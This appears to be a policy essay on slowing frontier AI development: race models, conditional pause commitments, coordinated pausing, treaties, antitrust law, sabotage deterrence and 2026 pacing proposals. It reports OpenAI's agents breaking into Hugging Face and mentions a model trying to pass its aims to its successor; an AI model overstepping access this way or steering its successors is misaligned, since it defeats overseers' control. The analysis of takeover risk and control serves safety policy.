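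Whether greater honesty makes up for losing the promise to pause depends on how governments respond to warnings. Suppose that under the old policy Anthropic would have admitted crossing a dangerous threshold half the time, because an admission had such serious consequences, and would have paused in 30 percent of those cases. Under the new policy it never pauses but admits the danger 90 percent of the time. Let *g* be the chance that a government slows the industry down after an admission if Anthropic does not pause. The chance that either Anthropic pauses or a government slows the industry down is then 0.15 + 0.35 × *g* under the old policy and 0.9 × *g* under the new one. The new policy does better only if *g* is above about 27 percent.

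Karnofsky and his critics disagree about the inputs to this calculation. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning that could have spurred others to act, and that a report in which a company admits high risk but justifies deployment will not have the same effect. If they are right, *g* is low and the old promise was worth more than the calculation implies. Karnofsky expects that in the present political climate a company that paused alone would look deluded, while its competitors would raise money and recruit staff more easily. He concludes that Anthropic should keep the option of pausing when doing so would persuade people, without binding itself to pause when it first believes its systems are dangerous.

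## How rivals respond to a conditional plan

A company that publishes its rule for responding to competitors also shows them how to influence its decisions. Anthropic's current competitor clauses offer stronger protections if close rivals have them, while OpenAI's 2025 clause allowed weaker protections if a rival's were weak. Rivals have reason to react differently to these two kinds of clause.

A promise to slow down if rivals do reduces the competitive disadvantage they face from being cautious. Suppose a rival is considering a protection that would delay its next model by two months. If Anthropic carries on regardless, the rival loses two months relative to Anthropic. If Anthropic has promised to match the protection, and matching also takes two months, the rival loses no ground to Anthropic, though it may still lose ground to others.

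A developer's threat to cut corners if rivals do can also encourage caution, because a rival gains less from carelessness that everyone will copy. But the rival has to consider that the developer may misjudge it. A careful rival that knows a rumour could set off a rush may prepare to rush too, and the developer may take those preparations as proof of the rumour. In the earlier example with a thorough plan and a quick one, the developer was better off without a conditional rule if adopting it raised the chance of a careless rival from 40 percent to more than about 47 percent.

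A company can promise to slow down once its rival does, or to stay careful until its rival cuts corners. If companies could observe each other perfectly, either rule would make each company careful exactly when its rival is. In practice, the rules fail in different ways. Under the first, two companies that are already racing may each wait forever for the other to slow down. Under the second, two careful companies will stay careful only until one wrongly concludes that the other has cut corners. If each company reviews the other every quarter, with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm per review, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 57 percent. Requiring two independent warnings at each review, each with the same error rate, lowers that chance to about 8 percent.

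Companies may also copy good practices that come with no conditions. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He is judging his own strategy, though, and a competitor that might adopt a disclosure policy to attract a few researchers would need a stronger reason to hold back its best model for six months.

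### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how competitors choose their level of caution. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*.

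A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e*, between 0 and 1, is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. One turns out to have a capability of 1.4 and the other 1.1.

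If both teams know both numbers, the leader can't set its safety level above 0.3 without giving the other team a way to win. At 0.4, for example, the leader's score would be 1.0, and the other team could beat it by cutting its own safety level below 0.1. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, it has to guess its rival's. When the rival sets its safety at half its own capability, a team with capability *c* and safety *s* has a chance of winning equal to its score, *c* − *s*. Its expected payoff is therefore *s* × (*c* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is also half of *c*. The leader sets its safety at 0.7, still wins, and runs a 30 percent risk.

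If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both choose full safety, because giving up a little safety wouldn't raise a team's chance of winning enough to make up for the added danger.

| What the teams know | Risk with capabilities 1.4 and 1.1 | Risk with capabilities 1.9 and 0.5 | Average risk over all races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 30% | 5% | 33% |
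| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Learning about the rival reduces the danger slightly when the leader is far ahead, because the leader feels less pressure to skimp on safety, but it increases the danger much more when the race is close. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. They also found that more teams and more enmity can increase it. In a close race where both teams' capabilities are known, halving the enmity would lower the risk from 70 to 40 percent. If teams knew neither their own nor one another's capabilities, having five teams instead of two would raise the risk from zero to 60 percent.

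The effect of information on risk depends on the model's parameters. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.4, so that cutting corners matters much more than skill. The average risk is then 60 percent if they know nothing, 82 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 73 percent if both know everything. Risk is still lowest when the teams know nothing, but teams that know their own capabilities are less dangerous if they also know each other's. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also treat the effect of information as dependent on the kind of race.

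AI companies can't choose to remain ignorant of where they stand in the race, since they know their own models and can test any that their rivals release. The theoretical model of the race also leaves out a good deal. For example, it assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and that finishing second does no harm. Its most useful lesson for a conditional plan is that a close race becomes more dangerous when all the teams can see how close it is.

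The teams in the model also can't make binding promises. With an enmity of 0.5 in the close race, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and expects a payoff of 0.6, while the other team expects 0.3. If both could bind themselves to full safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. With an enmity of 1, the trailing team would get nothing either way, so it would want a share of the winner's benefits before agreeing. To keep such a promise, the teams need to know about each other's protections. An inspector could confirm these without revealing how capable either team's model is.

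### Slowing down if everyone else does

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing whatever the others do. If that were right, assurances would be useless, because a company that knew its rivals were slowing down would still race. But many people in the industry say they would slow down if they were sure that everyone else would, which game theorists call an assurance problem.

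Suppose a company assigns a value of 4 to everyone slowing down, 3 to racing while the others slow, 2 to everyone racing, and 0 to slowing down alone. If it thinks the others will slow with probability *p*, it should slow when 4*p* is more than 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. If racing while the others slow were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice at any value of *p*, and the company would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that expected to dominate the world economy by getting ahead might well value racing that highly, even if its researchers say otherwise.

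Assurance gets harder to obtain as the number of companies grows. If rivals decide independently, a company in a group of three has to be about 82 percent sure of each of its two rivals, while a company in a group of five has to be about 90 percent sure of each of its four.

To avoid this, AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, suggests that a company commit to certain measures on condition that all the other leading companies do too. These are measures that would help if every leading company took them but would be burdensome and ineffective for one alone. AI Lab Watch says the company should also explain what would assure it that the others had committed. In the example, if all the others sign, a company gets 4 by signing and 2 by refusing, because its refusal leaves everyone racing. If any of the others refuses, the company gets 2 whether or not it signs,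 so signing never leaves it slowing down alone.

A company that plans to slow down if all its rivals do must be able to check that they have really slowed. The plan also gives every company a veto, including the least careful one. Suppose five companies are considering an agreement to slow down, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of signing. An agreement that needs all five has a 33 percent chance of taking effect, while one that needs at least four has a 74 percent chance. But the company left out may be the one that the others most wanted to slow down.

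### Pausing together after a dangerous test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI designed a scheme in 2023 that tells companies when to slow down as well as how. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
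3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and adds protections.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

A company loses less by admitting a bad result if its rivals pause too. If it has a four-month lead and pauses alone for three months, its lead shrinks to one month. If its rivals pause for the same three months, it keeps the full lead, so it has less reason to explain the result away.

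The scheme has four versions. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or hire the same auditor, whose contracts would let it notify all its clients when any model failed. Alternatively, a government could require the tests and pauses by law. Alaga and Schuett suggest letting employees report violations to a trusted body and giving an outside organisation the right to read documents and interview staff. They also want participants not to publish the weights of frontier models, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

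Alaga and Schuett leave two important definitions open. The first is how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause. A threshold set too low would cause needless pauses, and one set too high would miss dangerous models. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but such agreement is easy to reach when nobody has to define "sufficiently". The second is which models count as similar. A company whose model fell just outside the definition could keep working while the leader stopped, so companies would probably argue for definitions that exempted them.

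The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how Alaga and Schuett's scheme might work in practice. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. OpenAI therefore could not have notified its competitors promptly. Several outside experts thought the models might have reached the level OpenAI's policy calls "critical", at which the company has pledged to pause development, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told reporters that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Under the scheme, the other companies would also have had to decide whether their models were similar to OpenAI's.

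### Treaties with and without a trigger

In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten apply a similar idea to governments by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Countries would require strict oversight for training any model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

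Governments that doubt AI is dangerous could sign a treaty that requires a pause only if models fail an audit more easily than a ban, because they would expect the models to pass. Agreement would be harder after a failed audit. Governments whose companies are ahead would have strong reasons to dispute the finding, while those whose companies are behind would have reasons to support it. The treaty would need a way to settle the dispute within weeks, because if agreeing on a pause takes a year, the dangerous model may already be finished.

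Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would rather developers stop first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a halt led by the United States and China that would last until developers could proceed safely, potentially for decades. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

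The institute's researchers insist on global enforcement because they think a narrower halt would not last. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Inspectors can count chips and operations without deciding whether a model is dangerous, so this halt avoids the argument that could stall the conditional treaty. But it requires the largest sacrifice on the first day, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. The US-China slowdown in *AI 2040* falls between the two proposals, since it lets capabilities grow under inspection. A government that can't get others to agree to a halt could sign a conditional treaty and use it to build the inspection system a halt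 would need.

### Competition law

Companies in the same market can't freely agree to slow down. Alaga and Schuett conclude that antitrust law is one of the main obstacles to a coordinated pause. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. If three AI companies promised one another not to train stronger models for six months, their customers could argue that the companies had made such an agreement.

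A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court held that the law does not let an industry defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defended a pause by saying that competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

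Informal encouragement from officials may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 the US Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and held that they had no immunity even if government employees knew of the scheme or tacitly approved it. Public offers to competitors can also create legal risk. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against the parent company of U-Haul, a truck rental business, after accusing it of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. A company should get legal advice before announcing that it will slow down if its rivals do.

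Companies still have several options under antitrust law. They can lobby the government together for rules that bind them all. Each can adopt a safety standard on its own, and courts are generally more lenient towards shared technical standards than towards limits on output. Alaga and Schuett suggest that an auditor or other third party could pass on test results, which might ease some of the antitrust concerns. The safest option is a law that either requires the pause or exempts it from antitrust rules, but that returns the decision to the government.

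### What the steps of 2026 require

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warn that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for pacing the whole field. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

An early copy of the open letter had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of those at Google and its AI laboratory. Who signed matters more than the share of staff who did, because several of the signers have a say over the pace of training, unlike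 most employees.

The signers made no commitments. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option to pause later, not a pause now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. The statement addresses part of the assurance problem, since each company now knows that senior people at the others share its worry. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

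On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump prefers for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
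2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The executives also agreed that their companies would meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

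The accord could make each company more careful, but it gives rivals little assurance. The auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so a competitor learns what they found only if that company publishes it. The four layers also do not require a company to slow down, either after a bad result or when its rivals slow down. The regular meetings may be more useful, because companies could use them to agree on which test results are alarming. If they went on to discuss limits on training, they would run into competition law, which a voluntary accord does not change.

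Chinese President Xi Jinping had visited Washington a few days earlier. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Americans said the next exchange would take place by November 2026, while the Chinese and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said it would take place in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

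| Step | Who agreed to it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | More than 1,200 employees | Nothing, because they are asking the US government to act |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Set up four layers of checks and hold regular meetings, with no legal penalty for failing to |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments | Hold talks and set up the channel |

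The quoted announcements don't define an incident or oblige either government to report one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, but they didn't agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of accidents that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk a war. A similar duty for AI would be more useful than the channel itself. A channel also helps only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

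Even so, a working communication channel could prevent a switch in plans based on a misunderstanding. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese laboratory by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. China might take it for an attack by the American government and respond by racing harder. A prompt explanation would give Chinese officials a reason to check whether the break-in was an accident.

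### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Governments can also try to restrain a rival with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seems about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, or to lose control of its AI, other states would sabotage its project. Because every state expects this, none tries to gain such an advantage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because neither would survive.

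In one conditional plan, a state takes escalating action against a rival's AI project if the project looks destabilising. The plan's makers hope never to carry it out. The state could begin with spying, then covertly corrupt a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally to bombing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position, since data centres are easy to damage and hard to defend. They want states to make the stages of escalation clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, and eventually allow inspections.

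In Plan B of *AI 2040*, the United States sabotages China to extend its own lead. The threat of sabotage serves a different purpose under mutual deterrence, where taking the lead provokes an attack. A state that used sabotage to pull ahead would therefore invite sabotage from its rivals.

Many of the objections concern detection. A state can recognize a missile launch, but it may not be able to tell from outside whether a rival's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. It could act too late to prevent the rival from gaining an advantage, or attack another country because of a false alarm. If each of two states has a 5 percent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other's AI has begun to improve rapidly, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will make this mistake within ten years.

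Supporters reply that a project of this size is hard to hide. It needs vast amounts of chips and electricity, and many employees whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack. Spies who read a laboratory's messages might learn nearly as much as its managers. This argument is strong for a large training run but weaker for a discovery that lets a company get much more from the chips it already has. Even managers may not know when they have crossed a threshold, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research showed.

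Critics also fear that sabotage would escalate. Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear war would destroy a country, whereas sabotage usually only delays a project, so a determined state might accept the damage and continue. Its rival would then have to attack again or more violently. If each covert attack delays the project by three months and carries a 5 percent chance of serious retaliation, a two-year delay takes eight attacks and carries a 34 percent chance of provoking such retaliation at least once.

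Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). In response to the fear of escalation, they argue that a state can start with small, deniable attacks and give its rival time to negotiate. They add that the alternatives are dangerous too, because a state that expects a rival to gain permanent dominance might start a war anyway. These replies work best if the threat leads to a deal. A state that only wants to delay its rival would have to keep attacking, but if it offers to stop in return for inspections, the rival can end the attacks by accepting. Barnett and Scher's worry would still remain, because companies would need security that stops terrorists but leaves their projects open to foreign governments.

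A company can't lawfully sabotage a competitor, but the threat of sabotage by a foreign government still affects its plans. If the company responds to a careless domestic rival with similar capabilities by training its next model as fast as it can, a foreign government may see this as a bid for dominance and could sabotage the company's data centre.

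## How much safety a lead can buy

A company that can't persuade its rivals to slow down may still be far enough ahead to slow down alone for a while. It can use that time for safety work, but it has to speed up again before they catch up. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that slowing down matters because safety progress takes time, and a developer that never holds back its capability work may not have enough time at each stage.

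### When to stop waiting

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a careless rival. It plans to stop capability work for four months and keep two months in reserve, because the next stage will take longer if it is done safely and because the estimate of the lead may be wrong. In general,

length of the pause = (lead − reserve) ÷ lead lost per month of pause

If the rival advances at its usual pace, the developer loses a month of lead for every month it waits. But a rival that depends on copying the developer's work will slow down too. If the developer then loses only half a month of lead per month, a four-month lead would allow an eight-month pause.

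The developer should end the pause when its latest estimate of the lead falls to two months, regardless of the date. If the lead was really three months, the outcome depends on how soon the developer finds out.

| When the developer finds out | Safety work done | Lead left |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first month | 1 month | 2 months |
| After two months | 2 months | 1 month |
| After three months | 3 months | None |
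| At the end of the planned pause | 4 months | None, and the rival is a month ahead |

Slowing down can use up as much lead as stopping. A developer that works at half speed for eight months loses four months of lead. So does one that works at full speed for four months and then stops for four, and both end the eight months at the same level of capability. But the second developer has its strongest models throughout the four months it is stopped, while the first reaches that level only at the end.

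The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, therefore wants companies to "burn the lead" at the last possible moment, when they can do alignment research with AI on the brink of superintelligence. Plan C's main pause comes late for the same reason. Alexander wants all the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together until they have used up their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't.

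A company that saves its lead for later may lose it before using it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead to use. With a lead that short, a company that wanted to keep two months in reserve could not pause at all.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a different rule. One company stops capability research and moves its staff to alignment and products, then resumes if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. This uses some of the lead to find out whether rivals will cooperate. Irving thinks such a pause may be easier to get than a promise to stop if others do. The company can define the pause around its own teams, whereas a conditional promise requires it to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. His plan needs some of that evidence too, because the company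 must decide whether anyone has followed. It could decide beforehand to resume after, say, two months unless another leading company has verifiably stopped.

### Amodei's two essays

In 2023, Dario Amodei saw little use in a slowdown. In September 2026, he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could move faster than people could learn to understand and control them. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

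By pacing he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training does not have to halt. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

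In November, Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become mandatory. The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

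The remaining element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make later models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. AI companies have used models for years to write routine code and make chips run more efficiently, so a law banning all such help would be hard to apply.

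Anthropic adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. It moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research, as Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

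Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a full stop of six weeks would use up half its lead. The actual loss may be smaller. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about the same amount this autumn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) also notes that the delay covers pretraining, while the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues.

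### What the delays achieve

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland gives median results for two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automatable |
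|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

In the model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

The estimates for waiting periods assume more than anyone has promised. The longer estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic continues its experiment until AI reaches the milestones. Every figure is also the middle of a wide range.

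The results also depend on how much AI now contributes to research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably automate AI research fully during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows down. They brought their forecasts forward after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If AI helps less than that, keeping new models out of research will delay progress less. The AI Futures Project regards this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule and expect little delay.

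Delaying a training run slows progress so little because the rest of the research continues. During the delay, researchers can look for better algorithms, improve existing models with further training, and experiment on the chips that the run would have used. The January run then starts with a better recipe than the November run would have had. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the model would have made research 6 percent faster, a 42-day delay sets the company back about two and a half days of progress.

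A 14-day wait is shorter than the pretraining delay, but it recurs with each new model and directly limits what the model can do for research. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and the level of capability that worries him. Six waits total 12 weeks, but they delay progress by less than that because researchers can still use the previous model. If they work two-thirds as fast with it as with the new one, each wait delays progress by a little under five days. Six waits then delay it by four weeks, which happens to match Lifland's estimate for the second milestone.

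The delay to pretraining helps more against theft. Nobody can steal a model's weights before they exist, so Anthropic's security staff gain the full six weeks to prepare. The delay does much less to protect the company's research secrets, which continue to accumulate in the meantime.

The pretraining delay barely slows capabilities, so it uses up little of Anthropic's lead. The transfer of staff could slow capabilities more and use up more of the lead, but Lifland's estimate of two to three days covers only the pretraining delay.

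A company would have to restrict research itself to gain much more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power used for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as economists sometimes assume, cutting that share to 15 percent would roughly halve the speed, so a year's progress would take about two years.

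### How much time is enough

Larsen and Dean think even that extra year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to negotiate a lasting agreement such as Plan A or Plan S.

Amodei is more hopeful. In September he claimed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and in November he made the stronger claim that the right choices could make it "very small". A fall from 20 percent to 5, for example, would greatly reduce the risk without making it very small. He doesn't say outright that the United States could make the risk very small without China. Lifland infers that he thinks so from how little of the November essay is about international coordination.

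Amodei relies on export controls to protect the American lead in the meantime. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports three export control bills and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with this argument but doubts that good operations and moderate caution will make superintelligence safe.

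Lifland's group thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, because it does not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping on the research.

The two sides disagree mainly about how fast safety work reduces risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and each month of work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. If that share is 15 percent, the risk falls below 3 percent after a year and to about 1 percent after a year and a half. If the share is 3 percent, the risk is still about 14 percent after a year, and reaching 1 percent takes about eight years. A one-year lead is nearly enough in the first case, while in the second it is still worth using for safety work, but a treaty is also needed.

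The AI Futures Project's example from August falls between these cases. The group supposed that racing at full speed carried a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, and that limits on risk could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Using up the lead would then remove almost half the danger, though the group conceded that what remained was enormous. The example implied letting each of three companies run a risk of about 1 percent a month, whereas American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

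In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) builds on this example to ask whether a company could become safer without slowing down. In Gan's model, a company initially gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. Each step up in capability adds danger in the model, and so does each month that a capable model is in use. Slower progress gives safety research more time before each step, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

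When only a modest sacrifice is acceptable, the best way to reduce the danger in this model is to shift computing power from customers to safety work. If customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the transition, and most of the extra safety work comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. In a version where the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The company keeps its whole lead because no capability arrives later. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point.

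Gan presents these numbers as a scenario built from judgements about risk, and the result assumes that computing power reliably produces safety knowledge. Someone who thinks alignment needs new ideas, or years of experience with real systems, will expect a smaller benefit. Gan favours early safety work because what researchers learn early protects against everything that follows, but waiting can be better if safety research quickly becomes more productive. Alexander would wait because he expects advanced AI to make that research much more productive.

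A country may also be able to slow down without losing its lead. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. If that's right, and the American company's AI is no better, it could match the Chinese company's research speed with about 29 percent of its computing power, even if the Chinese company used everything it had for research. It could use the rest for safety, security and customers. This wouldn't help Anthropic against OpenAI or Google, which have computing power on a similar scale, unless all three accepted the same limit.

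### Safety cases or caps on research

Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what should make a company slow down. Amodei's proposal to block inadequately protected models is a form of pacing by safety case. A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop until it answers their concerns. This works like an if-then commitment, except that the auditors rather than the company judge whether the condition has been met.

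Writing for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that such a rule would act too late and too weakly. Rivals can steal a company's algorithms even if the company never deploys a dangerous model. A company that waits for the danger to become clear may not be able to stop in time, and other countries would have little time to arrange a pause of their own. Stopping now would show those countries that the company was serious.

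Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. They might favour some companies over others, or let dangerous work continue with official approval. They might also hold companies back for so long that an adversary overtakes them.

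Until the science improves, Westover prefers simple limits on research. A government could bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or cap their spending on computing power for research at, for example, 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026.

The same group made the strongest arguments for safety cases in its August proposal. It judged that limits on risk would be the best form of regulation if a government could carry them out well. A fixed cap on computing power adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when that time is least useful. It also does nothing about a company that catches its model trying to pass the model's own aims on to the next one. A rule based on risk would push the company to withdraw that model and to choose safer designs even when they cost more. But officials can apply a cap equally to every company, whereas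 they could use vague judgements about risk to punish a company they disliked.

A cap on capabilities research depends on accurate measurement. Larsen and Dean want companies to log and classify every job that runs on their chips, then publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. The difficult step is deciding what counts as capabilities research, since much safety work also makes models more useful. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This would keep companies from evading the cap by labeling capabilities work as safety research, but it also puts some useful safety research under the cap.

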